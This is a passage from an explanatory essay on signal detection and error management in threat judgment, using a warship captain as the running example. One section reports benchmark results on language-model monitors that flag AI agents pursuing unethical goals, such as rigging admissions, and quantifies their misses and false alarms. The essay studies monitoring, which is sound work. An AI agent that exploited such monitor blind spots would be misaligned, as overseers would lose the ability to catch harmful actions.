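| Radar alone | 84 | 1,580 | 5% |
| Radar and lookout, independent | 71 | 250 | 22% |
| Radar and lookout, errors correlated at 0.5 | 75 | 620 | 11% |

If the two tests are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 5.3. By requiring both, the captain misses 13 more attackers than with the radar alone, but flags far fewer benign aircraft than with a stricter radar criterion. A criterion strict enough to miss the same number of attackers would still flag about 720 benign aircraft.

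The captain can avoid the extra misses by calling the crew whenever the radar flags an aircraft and using the lookout's report only to decide whether to do something more drastic. Two flags fall far short of justifying an attack, because the captain should fire only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 96%. Reaching that probability would take five independent flags in a row, and only 42% of hostile aircraft would be flagged all five times.

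Correlated tests help less because they are often wrong about the same agents. An airliner that has strayed off its route and is descending towards the ship may look threatening to both the radar operator and the lookout. If both always made the same errors, the lookout would remove no false alarms.

Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one that is expensive or invasive. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up test. It saw good theoretical reasons for combining several kinds of evidence but found no serious studies of this approach in employee screening. Repeating the polygraph would probably achieve little. The Council mentions evidence that truthful people may react as liars do when others believe they are guilty, and a truthful employee who has just failed a polygraph is in that position.

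Requiring many coincidences before flagging someone does not always keep false positives low. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. These figures assume that the facts are independent. Pollanen shows that correlated facts are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, so a system that records someone's location every five minutes has much less evidence than it would from the same number of independent facts.

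### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms stop responding to alarms, including real ones. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this among computer security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred from them that most operators would have lost all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He also notes, as security circles have long known, that an intruder does best to tackle an alarm system during normal operations, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax when the alarm goes off.

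Suppose the captain's crew correctly come to believe that most calls are false, and answer only half of them. The ship is then unprepared for 58 of the 100 attackers instead of 16. The crew also make fewer needless responses, but this offsets little of the harm, and the average cost per aircraft rises from 0.32 to 0.66. The captain should prefer a criterion of 1.5 if it would persuade the crew to answer every call, because the average cost would then be only 0.37. The standard formula gives the wrong threshold here unless the cost of a false alarm includes its effect on how people respond to later alarms.

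*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in computer security: acting on every alarm is costly when intruders are rare, but a detector is useless if nobody acts on its alarms.

### Alarms about AI agents

Developers now use software monitors to watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. A monitor, which is frequently a language model itself, raises an alarm when an agent seems to be doing something harmful.

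*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it is working towards something unethical, such as rigging university admissions. Half of the benchmark's sequences are unethical. To estimate how monitors would perform in use, the researchers instead assumed a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of user requests to language models that are malicious. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave.

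Google's Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical sequences. If 8% of sequences were unethical, 35% of its flags would be right, which implies that it also flagged about 14% of the ethical ones. Its error rates are therefore close to those of the captain's radar. If 1% of sequences were unethical, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most advanced model the researchers could use, missed 31% of the unethical sequences, but all of its flags were right. Its flags may be less reliable where misbehaviour is rarer. The test included only a few hundred ethical sequences, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If 1 in 1,000 sequences were unethical, about 88% of the flags would be wrong at that rate. *PreAct-Bench* required models to miss no more than a quarter of unethical sequences and to be right in at least 70% of their flags. None of the seven models for which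 it reports these figures met both requirements.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted the false alarms of existing monitors on three other benchmarks. Across four combinations of monitor and benchmark, 239 of 510 alarms were false, with rates from 39% to 58%. On a larger benchmark, 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. They attribute the false alarms partly to developers' preference for monitors that are unlikely to miss unsafe behaviour.

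They do not state what share of the sequences was unsafe, so their figures cannot show how many alarms would be false in ordinary use. If a monitor had the captain's error rates, 16% of its alarms would be false on a benchmark where half of the sequences were unsafe, and 95% would be false if 1% were unsafe.

Yan and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge the 510 alarms again and pick out those most likely to be false. Of its first 27 choices, 18 were false, compared with 12 when the researchers used the monitors' own scores. Of its first 104, 50 were false, which matched the monitors' scores and was about what random selection would give. A ranking method the researchers trained for the purpose found 65. The features that misled the monitors may also have misled the small model, or it may have been a poor judge of safety. A stronger model might do better if its errors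 were not too closely correlated with the monitor's.

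## Biased beliefs or accurate beliefs with a low threshold for action

An agent can behave cautiously because it overestimates danger, or because it judges danger accurately and has a low threshold for action. The two kinds of agent can behave identically until circumstances change.

Suppose two captains face the aircraft of the worked example, where 1% are hostile, the sensitivity is 2, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless call to stations. The first estimates probabilities correctly and calls the crew whenever the chance of hostility exceeds about 1%. The second multiplies the true odds of hostility by 100, and so believes that about half of all unidentified aircraft are hostile, but calls the crew only when hostility seems more likely than not. True odds of 1 to 100 seem even to the second captain, so both call the crew for exactly the same aircraft. Each misses 16% of attackers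 and calls the crew needlessly for 16% of benign aircraft.

### When the two designs come apart

Suppose the crew are exhausted, so that a needless call does 20 units of harm instead of 1. A miss is then only 5 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the first captain raises the threshold from 1% to 17%. The second captain still calls the crew whenever hostility seems more likely than not, so calls them for the same aircraft as before. The table adds a third captain, who has the second captain's inflated beliefs but, like the first, sets the threshold according to how harmful each error is.

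| Captain | Needless calls per 100 benign aircraft, if each costs 1 | Average cost per aircraft, if a needless call costs 1 | Average cost per aircraft, if a needless call costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, threshold set from the costs | 16 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Inflated belief, acts if hostility seems more likely than not | 16 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Inflated belief, threshold set from the costs | 90 | 0.90 | 8.4 |

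With an exhausted crew, the second captain's average cost is more than three times the 1.00 that a captain would incur by never calling the crew.

The third captain counts the harm of a miss twice, first in estimating the chance of attack and again in setting the threshold for action. Even with a rested crew, this captain acts as if a miss were 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and calls the crew for a 0.01% chance of attack. Two careful people can make this error together if a radar operator exaggerates the danger to be safe and a captain takes the estimate at face value, then applies an already cautious threshold. Developers can make the same mistake with a machine-learning model if they weight misses heavily in training, which can inflate the model's probabilities, and then set a low threshold on its output.

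An inflated belief also causes problems when someone uses it for more than one decision. In the earlier example with three responses, the captain should fire only if the probability of hostility exceeds 96%. The second captain's inflated estimate reaches that level when the true probability is only 20%. Firing on such an aircraft has an expected harm of 400 units, compared with about 5 for calling the crew. Out of 10,000 aircraft, the second captain would fire on about 27 of the 100 hostile ones and on 46 benign ones, while the first captain would almost never fire. To match the first captain, the second would have to wait for an apparent probability of 99.96%, and anyone who knew enough to set that threshold could correct the belief instead.

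### The evolutionary case for biased judgment

Haselton and Buss's error management theory concerns biased inferences as well as cautious actions. They argue that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missing a mating opportunity was worse for ancestral men than a failed pursuit. They added that a difference in the benefits of the two correct answers would have the same effect as a difference in the costs of the two errors.

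Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, derived the theory's central claim from signal detection theory and extended it to many other biases, including several that concern danger. In one example, an animal sees something that may be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, and moving away from one wastes one unit of energy. If failing to notice a snake means a loss of 50 units, the animal should move away even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look like that. Haselton and Nettle describe the stick as over five times more likely given the evidence, but that leaves out the base rate. With the base rate included, the chance of a snake is only about 2%.

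They call this the threshold for adopting the belief that there is a snake, and define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." An animal that moves away because it sees a 2% chance of a snake meets that definition, as does one that is convinced it has seen a snake.

Some of Haselton and Nettle's evidence concerns perception. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that grew quieter. Haselton and Nettle argue that this bias gives a listener time to prepare for whatever is approaching, since being ready too early usually does less harm than being ready too late.

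### Why caution needs no false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010) make the most detailed criticism of this argument in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. They distinguish a behavioural bias, which means making one kind of error more often than the other, from a cognitive bias, which means holding beliefs that depart systematically from those Bayes' rule would give. In their example, the actor George Clooney will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and fail 98% of the time without believing anything false.

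McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory adds nothing to expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing the action with the best average result, if it claims only that people should avoid the more costly error. They assume that choices are noisy, so people choose the better action more reliably when more is at stake. At their illustrative noise level, their formula implies that a person must be 87% sure of a danger to take a precaution nine times in ten if a miss and a false alarm are equally costly. The figure falls to 29% if a miss is 5 times as costly, and to 8% if it is 20 times as costly. Most of the fall comes at modest cost ratios, so a strong tendency towards caution doesn't require distorted beliefs or an extreme difference in costs.

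An observer who sees only the cautious behaviour could explain it in several ways. The person may think the danger is likely, think a miss would be very harmful, or think misses are worse than false alarms in this kind of situation. McKay and Efferson show that an increase in any of the three makes caution more frequent, and that an increase in one can outweigh a decrease in another. Someone who overreacts to strangers might underestimate how many are hostile but greatly overestimate the harm a hostile one would do.

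McKay and Efferson think a more distinctive version of the theory survives. Selection could favour false beliefs because they produce cautious behaviour. But this requires some constraint that prevents the mind from forming accurate beliefs. Without one, the best listener would estimate correctly when an approaching object will arrive, and then get ready early. An early estimate is an improvement only over a late one or one that errs in both directions. McKay and Efferson suggest two possible constraints. A general-purpose mind might have to perform worse in some domains to perform well in others, or the brain circuitry for Bayesian inference might take too much energy. They note that the first is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychologists' usual view of the mind as a collection of specialised modules.

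In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) similarly separate cognitive biases from outcome biases. They hold that outcome biases are suboptimal, whereas cognitive biases can be optimal. The second captain's cognitive bias is optimal while the crew are rested, because the exaggerated belief and the simple rule for acting on it together produce the best available behaviour. However, Marshall and colleagues were unconvinced by then-recent explanations of why selection would favour overestimating one's chances in a conflict, or deceiving oneself to deceive others.

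### When a biased belief could pay

In the same issue of the journal, Johnson and colleagues proposed several constraints of the kind McKay and Efferson had asked for. Animals often cannot keep track of how probable and how harmful each error is, and combining the two takes effort and introduces further mistakes. A biased belief might use less energy than an accurate one, allow a faster response, or evolve more easily from existing abilities. Selection will also keep a population's beliefs biased if every route to accurate ones passes through a stage that is worse than the present one.

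Johnson and colleagues support this with evidence that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning. This suggests that some constraint exists, but it doesn't show that the resulting errors lean towards caution. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people usually moved their criterion less than the costs required. Limited computation also supports a low threshold at least as well as it supports a biased belief, since an animal that bolts at every loud rustle doesn't need to estimate the chance of a predator.

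Biased beliefs have a clearer advantage when the rule for action is fixed. Suppose standing orders require the captain to call the crew only when an attack is more likely than not. With accurate beliefs, the captain would miss 90% of attackers, at an average cost of 0.90 per aircraft. Inflating the odds a hundredfold would reduce the cost to 0.32. A similar constraint may have applied to natural selection if the mechanism that turned beliefs into actions was hard to change. But the advantage depends on the orders staying the same. If the navy later lowered the threshold to 1%, a captain with the same inflated beliefs would be correcting for the unequal error costs twice.

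Biased beliefs might also reduce the need to gather information. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler, in which individuals decide whether to fight over a resource. Overconfidence succeeds in the model when individuals are uncertain about each other's strength and the resource is valuable enough compared with what they lose by fighting. Overconfident individuals behave like fully informed rational actors who add a particular premium for risk, but need much less information. However, their mistaken belief is about their own strength, and the model doesn't show that exaggerating an opponent's hostility would also be beneficial.

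Someone who has to persuade others may benefit from believing an exaggeration, if listeners can detect insincerity. A lookout who thinks an attack is unlikely may fail to rouse the crew, where a frightened lookout would succeed. But the frightened lookout will also make worse decisions when acting alone, and the crew will learn to discount warnings from someone who is always frightened. Selection would favour the false belief only if the gain in persuasion outweighed these disadvantages.

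A biased belief would be less troublesome if it could adapt. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, argues that people learn how much evidence to require before believing something they cannot directly perceive, such as another person's honesty. He accepts that people may inherit biases in perception and emotion, but points out that women past menopause, and women strongly interested in a committed relationship, do not show the scepticism about men's commitment that Haselton and Buss described. For these women, wrongly believing in a man's commitment probably does less harm, or missing a relationship does more. If Fox is right, a learned bias could adjust when the harm from each error changes, which the second captain's bias did not do. It could still mislead when one belief serves several decisions, because a standard of evidence that suits one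 decision may be far too low for another.

### Measuring belief and action

An experiment can separate the two designs only if they lead to different responses. One approach is to penalize both errors equally, so that a person who answers "hostile" presumably thinks hostility more likely than not. McKay and Efferson discuss a foraging experiment that did this, in which participants predicted whether the next attempt to find food would succeed. They tended to predict streaks, although the outcomes were random. But in a random sequence every way of guessing earns the same on average, so a person with accurate beliefs had no reason to avoid predicting streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest telling participants that a sequence contains exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two attempts succeed, the chance that the third will is 48/98, so anyone who predicts another success lowers their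 expected earnings because of a false belief.

Haselton and Buss asked people in their courtship studies to rate others' intentions. Such ratings come closer to measuring belief than a record of who approached whom, and McKay and Efferson agree that studies of this kind point to biased beliefs. If men and women watch the same conversation and disagree about a woman's interest, they cannot both be unbiased unless different past experiences justify different expectations. Haselton and Buss's first study offers only limited support for a bias specific to potential partners. Men saw more sexual interest than women did (3.70 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), but they did so when judging men's behaviour as well as women's.

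#### Angry faces, base rates and penalties

Lynn and Barrett describe a design for studying social threat that they and a colleague used in a 2012 experiment. The experimenter can set how many faces are angry, how closely angry faces resemble the others, and how many points participants gain or lose for each answer. Because participants earn points by answering, the design measures bias in how they act.

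Lynn and Barrett's calculations show why such a bias may reveal little about belief. They set the sensitivity at 2 and award 10 points for every correct answer. If 30% of faces are angry and each error loses 10 points, the best response bias is 0.4, a slight reluctance to answer "angry". If half the faces are angry, but a false alarm loses 15 points and a miss only 1, the best response bias is also 0.4. A participant with that bias might think angry faces are rare, or might only be avoiding the larger penalty. An experimenter can change the base rate and the penalties separately to see which of them the participant has misjudged.

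#### Self-protection and revenge

In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011) had 249 American students imagine themselves as soldiers in Iraq and sort faces into enemies and friends. None of the students identified as Arab or Middle Eastern. One group first imagined being ambushed in a hostile city, and another imagined that a fighter had ambushed a friend and was now vulnerable to retaliation. A control group imagined visiting a foreign market. Each student then judged each of 32 faces three times. An E for enemy or an F for friend flashed over the face for 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the student had 1.5 seconds to press a key.

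The faces were Arab or Western, male or female, and slightly angry or neutral. The experimenters told the students that enemies and friends were equally common in every category, but the students' answers still depended on all three features. The table shows the results for male faces. Positive numbers indicate a readiness to answer "enemy" (the reverse of the sign of c).

| Face | After imagining a market visit | After imagining an ambush | After imagining revenge |
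|---|---|---|---|
| Arab, angry | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Arab, neutral | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Western, angry | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Western, neutral | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

After the market-visit story, students were about as ready to call an angry Western man an enemy as an angry Arab man. After either of the other stories, they were suspicious only of the angry Arab man. Imagined danger did not make them more suspicious overall. Their average readiness to answer "enemy" across all eight kinds of face was −0.04 after the ambush story and −0.05 after the market-visit story. Becker and colleagues interpret the pattern as error management, but a generally lower threshold would have raised suspicion of Western faces too.

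The students were better at telling the letters apart after imagining an ambush than after imagining revenge. Becker and colleagues describe the revenge group's decline relative to the control group as only a trend. They treated faces instead of students as the cases in their statistical tests, so the results are a weak guide to how much the effects vary between people.

Researchers studying a language model can sometimes compare its answer with its internal representation, but this experiment recorded key presses, which are actions. Becker and colleagues mention no reward or penalty for either answer, so the responses may be closer to beliefs than those in a task with unequal penalties. But the students were imagining a war and could have considered one mistake worse than the other. A student who thought it worse to accuse a Western ally than an Arab one would have produced a similar pattern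 without believing that Arabs were more often enemies.

#### Effects of threat in other experiments

Other experiments have not consistently found that threat lowers the criterion. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* compared trials in which participants might receive an electric shock with trials in which they were safe. The threat raised their sensitivity from 1.55 to 1.66 and had no detectable effect on their criterion. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, participants tried to identify aggressive actions, and the threat of a shock changed neither their sensitivity nor their criterion. But they answered "aggressive" more readily when an onlooker appeared frightened. A frightened onlooker is some evidence of aggression, so a person with accurate beliefs could also have answered this way.

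*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* found a more selective effect. Participants saw a series of televisions and telephones and judged which of two factories they were visiting, one of which was undesirable for them. Those under threat needed weaker evidence than others to conclude that they were in the undesirable factory, but not to conclude that they were in the desirable one. This comes closer to showing a distorted belief, because participants were judging where they were rather than choosing a precaution. However, people may judge another person's intentions differently from how they judge whether they are in an undesirable place.

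## Waiting for more evidence or responding at once

A captain who is unsure about an aircraft can often keep watching it. Another look may settle the question, but it also gives an attacker more time to strike. The formula for the best criterion assumed that the captain had to choose after a single look. If the captain can look again, he or she needs two thresholds, one for treating the aircraft as hostile and one for treating it as benign, and keeps watching while the evidence lies between them.

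### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out where to put the two thresholds. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the method that statisticians now call the sequential probability ratio test. It has three steps:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each look, work out the likelihood ratio of what it showed and add its natural logarithm to the total.
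3. Treat the aircraft as hostile if the total reaches an upper bound and as benign if it reaches a lower bound. Otherwise, look again.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence. If M is the miss rate the captain will accept and F is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the bounds are

upper bound = ln((1 − M)/F), lower bound = ln(M/(1 − F)).

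This is because a total at the upper bound always corresponds to the same likelihood ratio, which must therefore equal the frequency with which hostile aircraft end there divided by the frequency with which benign ones do. Those frequencies should be 1 − M and F, so the likelihood ratio at the bound must be (1 − M)/F. The same argument gives the lower bound.

Suppose each look has a sensitivity of 1 and the captain will accept a 1% rate of each kind of error. The bounds are then 4.6 and −4.6. A look of strength x adds x − 0.5 to the total, so a look of strength 1.5 adds 1 and a look of strength 0 subtracts 0.5. On average, each look raises the total by 0.5 if the aircraft is hostile and lowers it by 0.5 if it is benign. Because 1% of cases end at the wrong bound, the total moves an average of 4.5 toward the correct one, which takes an average of 9 looks.

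A captain who fixed the number of looks in advance would need about 22. The combined sensitivity of several independent looks grows with the square root of their number, and error rates of 1% require a combined sensitivity of 4.65. The sequential test is faster because it stops early when the evidence is clear, though a few ambiguous aircraft will take more than 22 looks. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate a saving of 58% in this case. They prove that when the two error rates are equal, the saving lies between 36% and 75% and grows as errors become rarer.

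These figures hold only if evidence arrives continuously. When the captain takes separate looks, the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that this makes Wald's bounds only approximate. In the example, the captain would actually take about 10 looks and make each error about 0.6% of the time. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, with exactly the right bounds, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer looks on average, whether the aircraft is hostile or benign.

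A captain who fears misses more than false alarms should set unequal bounds. Accepting a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 10% puts the upper bound at 2.3 and the lower bound at −6.8. The captain then needs about 5 looks to react to a hostile aircraft and about 12 to clear a benign one. A captain who accepted no misses would have no lower bound and could never clear a benign aircraft.

The test assumes that the looks are independent. A captain who added up ten looks that were all misleading for the same reason would become far too confident. When evidence is added up, many small provocations can also eventually justify a response that none would justify alone. Simpler rules sometimes do as well in practice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a single calibrated threshold for stopping unsafe model outputs was competitive with sequential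 tests and raised alarms earlier.

### When an attacker may strike first

Wald's test counts looks but not what may happen between them. Suppose a hostile aircraft has a probability h of striking before the captain's next look. As before, a miss costs 100 units and a needless call to stations costs 1, and each further look takes 0.1 units of the lookouts' attention. If the current probability of hostility is q, calling the crew now has an expected cost of 1 − q and dismissing the aircraft has an expected cost of 100q. Waiting costs at least 0.1 + 100hq, even if the next look would reveal the truth with certainty. The captain should therefore call the crew at once if

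1 − q < 0.1 + 100hq,

and should dismiss the aircraft at once if 100q < 0.1 + 100hq. Waiting can be worthwhile only between these limits.

| Chance that a hostile aircraft strikes before the next look | Waiting can be best only if the probability of hostility is |
|---|---|
| 1% | between 0.1% and 45% |
| 10% | between 0.11% and 8% |
| 50% | between 0.2% and 1.8% |
| 90% | never |

As an early strike becomes more likely, the upper limit falls steeply because waiting leaves the ship exposed. The lower limit rises because an attacker may strike before the captain can use the next look. When the chance of an early strike is 90%, the limits have met, and the captain should decide after the first look, using the ordinary threshold of about 1%. Real looks are imperfect, so the best limits are closer together than in the table.

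Calling the crew early also gives the captain more time to decide whether to fire. In the earlier example with three responses, firing on a benign aircraft does 500 units of harm. With a 10% chance of a strike before each look, a captain who could not call the crew should fire once the probability of hostility exceeded 98%, however good the next look might be. With the crew at stations, the threshold rises to 99.6%.

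### Why a deadline lowers the evidence required

Sometimes the captain knows roughly when time to decide will run out, for example when the aircraft will come within range. Ship and missile crews may have only minutes. Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that, with such a deadline, the best bounds move towards each other over time and finally meet. As the deadline nears, waiting allows fewer further looks and carries a greater risk of running out of time.

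At the last look, the captain again has a single threshold for deciding. Frazier and Yu assume equal error costs, so their bounds meet at a probability of 50%. With the captain's error costs, the bounds would meet at about 1%. Given the same 5% chance that an aircraft is hostile, the captain might keep watching if it is far away but call the crew to stations immediately if it is close.

The proof requires that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as making an error. Otherwise the judge may prefer to let time run out rather than guess, and the bounds can move apart. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) also predict that people should start lowering their thresholds earlier when the deadline is shorter or when they are less sure of its timing.

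Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline is the same whichever answer is true, but only a hostile agent will attack. If a hostile aircraft has a 10% chance of attacking before each look, ten looks without an attack reduce the odds of hostility to about a third of their earlier value. A captain who ignored this would be too suspicious of an aircraft that had circled for an hour without attacking.

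People respond to time pressure in roughly this way. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, asked four people to judge whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. Participants won a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and tried to earn points as fast as possible. Halfway through, without telling them, the experimenters began cancelling trials that ran past a random deadline. The deadline was set to cancel about 10% of trials if participants did not speed up. Participants became faster and less accurate. Their estimated bounds had already declined during each trial, and now declined more steeply.

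The earlier decline made sense because the trials varied in difficulty. Someone who is still unsure after a long look is probably facing a hard trial, where further looking will help little. Further looking may also help little with an aircraft that remains ambiguous after many looks. The experiment had four participants, whose bounds had different shapes, so it shows that people can adjust in this way but not how many do.

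### Separating a biased start from biased evidence

Psychologists analyse such experiments with the drift-diffusion model, a continuous version of Wald's test. It describes a running total of evidence that drifts towards one of two bounds while fluctuating at random. The model has four main parameters:

- The starting point is how close the total is to each bound before any evidence arrives.
- The drift rate is how fast, and in which direction, the evidence moves the total.
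- The separation of the bounds is how much evidence the person requires, and so measures caution.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the picture and pressing the key.

Signal detection theory uses only the answers people give, whereas the drift-diffusion model also uses how long they take. Response times help separate two biases that can lead to the same errors. Suppose the running total of evidence moves 1 unit per second toward the correct answer, with random variation of 1 unit over a second. One biased judge starts 0.3 units closer to "hostile". Another starts in the middle but reads all evidence as slightly more hostile than it is, which adds 0.4 units per second toward "hostile".

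| Judge | False alarms and misses, bounds at ±1 | False alarms and misses, bounds at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 12% and 12% | 1.8% and 1.8% |
| Starts closer to "hostile" | 23% and 6% | 3.3% and 1.0% |
| Reads evidence as more hostile | 23% and 6% | 8.3% and 0.4% |

With the narrow bounds, nobody could tell the two biased judges apart by their error counts. With the wide bounds, the judge with the biased start makes only slightly more false alarms than an unbiased judge, because the evidence outweighs the starting bias. The judge with biased evidence makes more than four times as many as an unbiased judge, because each extra second adds more biased evidence. Giving people more time therefore works better against a biased start than against biased evidence.

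### Experiments on the decision to shoot

Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced the first-person shooter task in 2002 to study whether a person's race affects decisions to shoot them. Participants watch a series of street scenes until a man appears holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They press "shoot" or "don't shoot" as quickly as they can. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) describes the usual scoring. Participants earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

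A miss therefore scores 50 points less than the correct answer, and a false alarm scores 25 less. A participant who wants to maximise points should shoot when the probability of a gun exceeds one third. In the usual design, half the men of each race are armed, so this threshold should be the same for Black and white targets.

When participants in simulated shooting tasks have 630 milliseconds to respond, they shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. When they have 850 milliseconds, the difference tends to appear in response times instead of errors. They are faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Trained police officers also tend to show the difference in response times.

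Signal detection analyses attributed the bias to a lower criterion for Black targets, and several things seemed to move the criterion. *Shoot, or Don't Shoot?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants first read about a string of armed robberies. Those who read that the suspects were Black set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets than white ones, while those who read about white suspects showed no bias. In a different experiment, threatening backgrounds lowered the criterion generally, and the racial difference disappeared.

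Pleskac and colleagues applied the drift-diffusion model to four unpublished data sets from white American students. The model separates a biased starting point, where participants would lean towards shooting Black men before examining the object, from biased evidence, where the same phone would look less harmless in a Black man's hand.

| Participants | Trials each | Time allowed | Where racial bias appeared |
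|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 100 | 850 ms | Response times |
| 116 | 80 | 630 ms | Errors |
| 38 | 320 | 750 ms | Weakly in both |
| 108 | 320 | 630 ms | Errors |

They found that the effect of race on the underlying process was stable across the four studies, though it appeared in different measurements. In the study of 38 people, according to the model, race affected the evidence from harmless objects but not from guns. The model can also explain the role of time pressure. A short deadline forces people to bring their bounds closer together, so biased evidence more often carries them to the wrong bound. With more time, they can keep the bounds farther apart, and the bias mostly slows them down.

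The study of 38 people also showed that a change in the evidence can look like a change in the criterion in a signal detection analysis. The experimenters blurred some of the objects, which should make guns and phones harder to tell apart, but the analysis showed a shift in the criterion instead. This kind of analysis models harmless objects as pure noise, although a phone provides some evidence of its own, which blurring also weakens. The lower criteria in the earlier experiments might therefore partly reflect changes in what participants saw.

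Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, applied the same approach to information people receive before an encounter. In this line of research, correct information from a police dispatcher improved the decisions of both civilians and officers and eliminated the racial bias. The modelling results suggest that the information changed how people gathered evidence during the decision rather than making them lean towards shooting in advance.

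Not every study finds racial bias in how people accumulate evidence. In *Examining Racial Bias in Evidence Accumulation*, Carrillo (2024) ran two studies in which people searched for guns and other objects after seeing racial cues. Race had no significant effect on how efficiently they searched or how fast evidence accumulated, though they found guns more efficiently than other objects. These results may not conflict with those of studies that found bias, because searching for an object differs from judging one in a man's hand.

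Participants in all these experiments must choose within a second. An officer in the street who does not shoot can still decide to later, and meanwhile can take cover, keep watching or order the man to drop what he is holding.

### Asking instead of watching

Such an order is a probe, an action that draws out new evidence. A captain can radio an aircraft, a sentry can issue a challenge, and a language model can ask a user to clarify a request. A probe is more informative when hostile and benign agents respond to it more differently. Suppose 80% of benign pilots answer a hail but only 20% of hostile ones do. Silence then multiplies the odds of hostility by 4, and an answer divides them by 4. At a base rate of 1%, silence raises the probability of hostility to 3.9% and an answer lowers it to 0.25%. On average, the hail moves the total in Wald's test by 0.83 in the correct direction, while a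 look with a sensitivity of 1 moves it by 0.5. The hail would provide no evidence if hostile pilots answered as often and as convincingly as benign ones.

Waiting for an answer also takes time. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) models a decision-maker who chooses among tests with unpredictable costs and can abandon a test before it finishes. The captain who hails an aircraft similarly has to decide how long to wait for a reply. In such models, tests reveal which hypothesis is true but do not affect which one is true.

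Probing another agent can change the situation the probe is meant to measure. A hostile pilot who is hailed learns that the ship has noticed the aircraft, and may attack earlier as a result. If hailing raises the chance that a hostile pilot strikes before the next look from 10% to 30%, it adds 20q units to the expected loss while the crew is unprepared, where q is the probability of hostility. When q is 1%, the added loss is 0.2 units, which the information may justify. When q is above about 5%, the added loss exceeds the expected loss from calling the crew. The captain should then call the crew first and hail afterwards, when an early strike would do much less harm.

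A challenge may also provoke an attack from an agent that did not intend one. This risk can be serious even if very few benign agents react that way, because they so outnumber hostile ones. If 1% of aircraft are hostile and a challenge leads 1% of the benign ones to attack, challenging every aircraft would nearly double the number of attackers.

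## Aircraft shot down by mistake

Some real crews facing decisions much like the captain's have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. A crew may do this because it is willing to fire on too little evidence, because it overestimates how common attackers are, or because its evidence doesn't reliably distinguish attackers from harmless aircraft. All three causes can lead to the same outcome, so investigators have to work out what the crew saw, what it believed and how long it had to decide.

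Most of these cases involve a transponder, a radio on an aircraft that answers a coded query with a code of its own. Armed forces call the system identification friend or foe, or IFF. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the equipment sending the query may have failed.

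### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for about an hour. They did not treat it as hostile, because Iraq was not at war with the United States and Iraqi pilots often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. The Navy blamed the captain for failing to defend his ship, and new rules stressed that commanders need not wait for an attacker to fire first.

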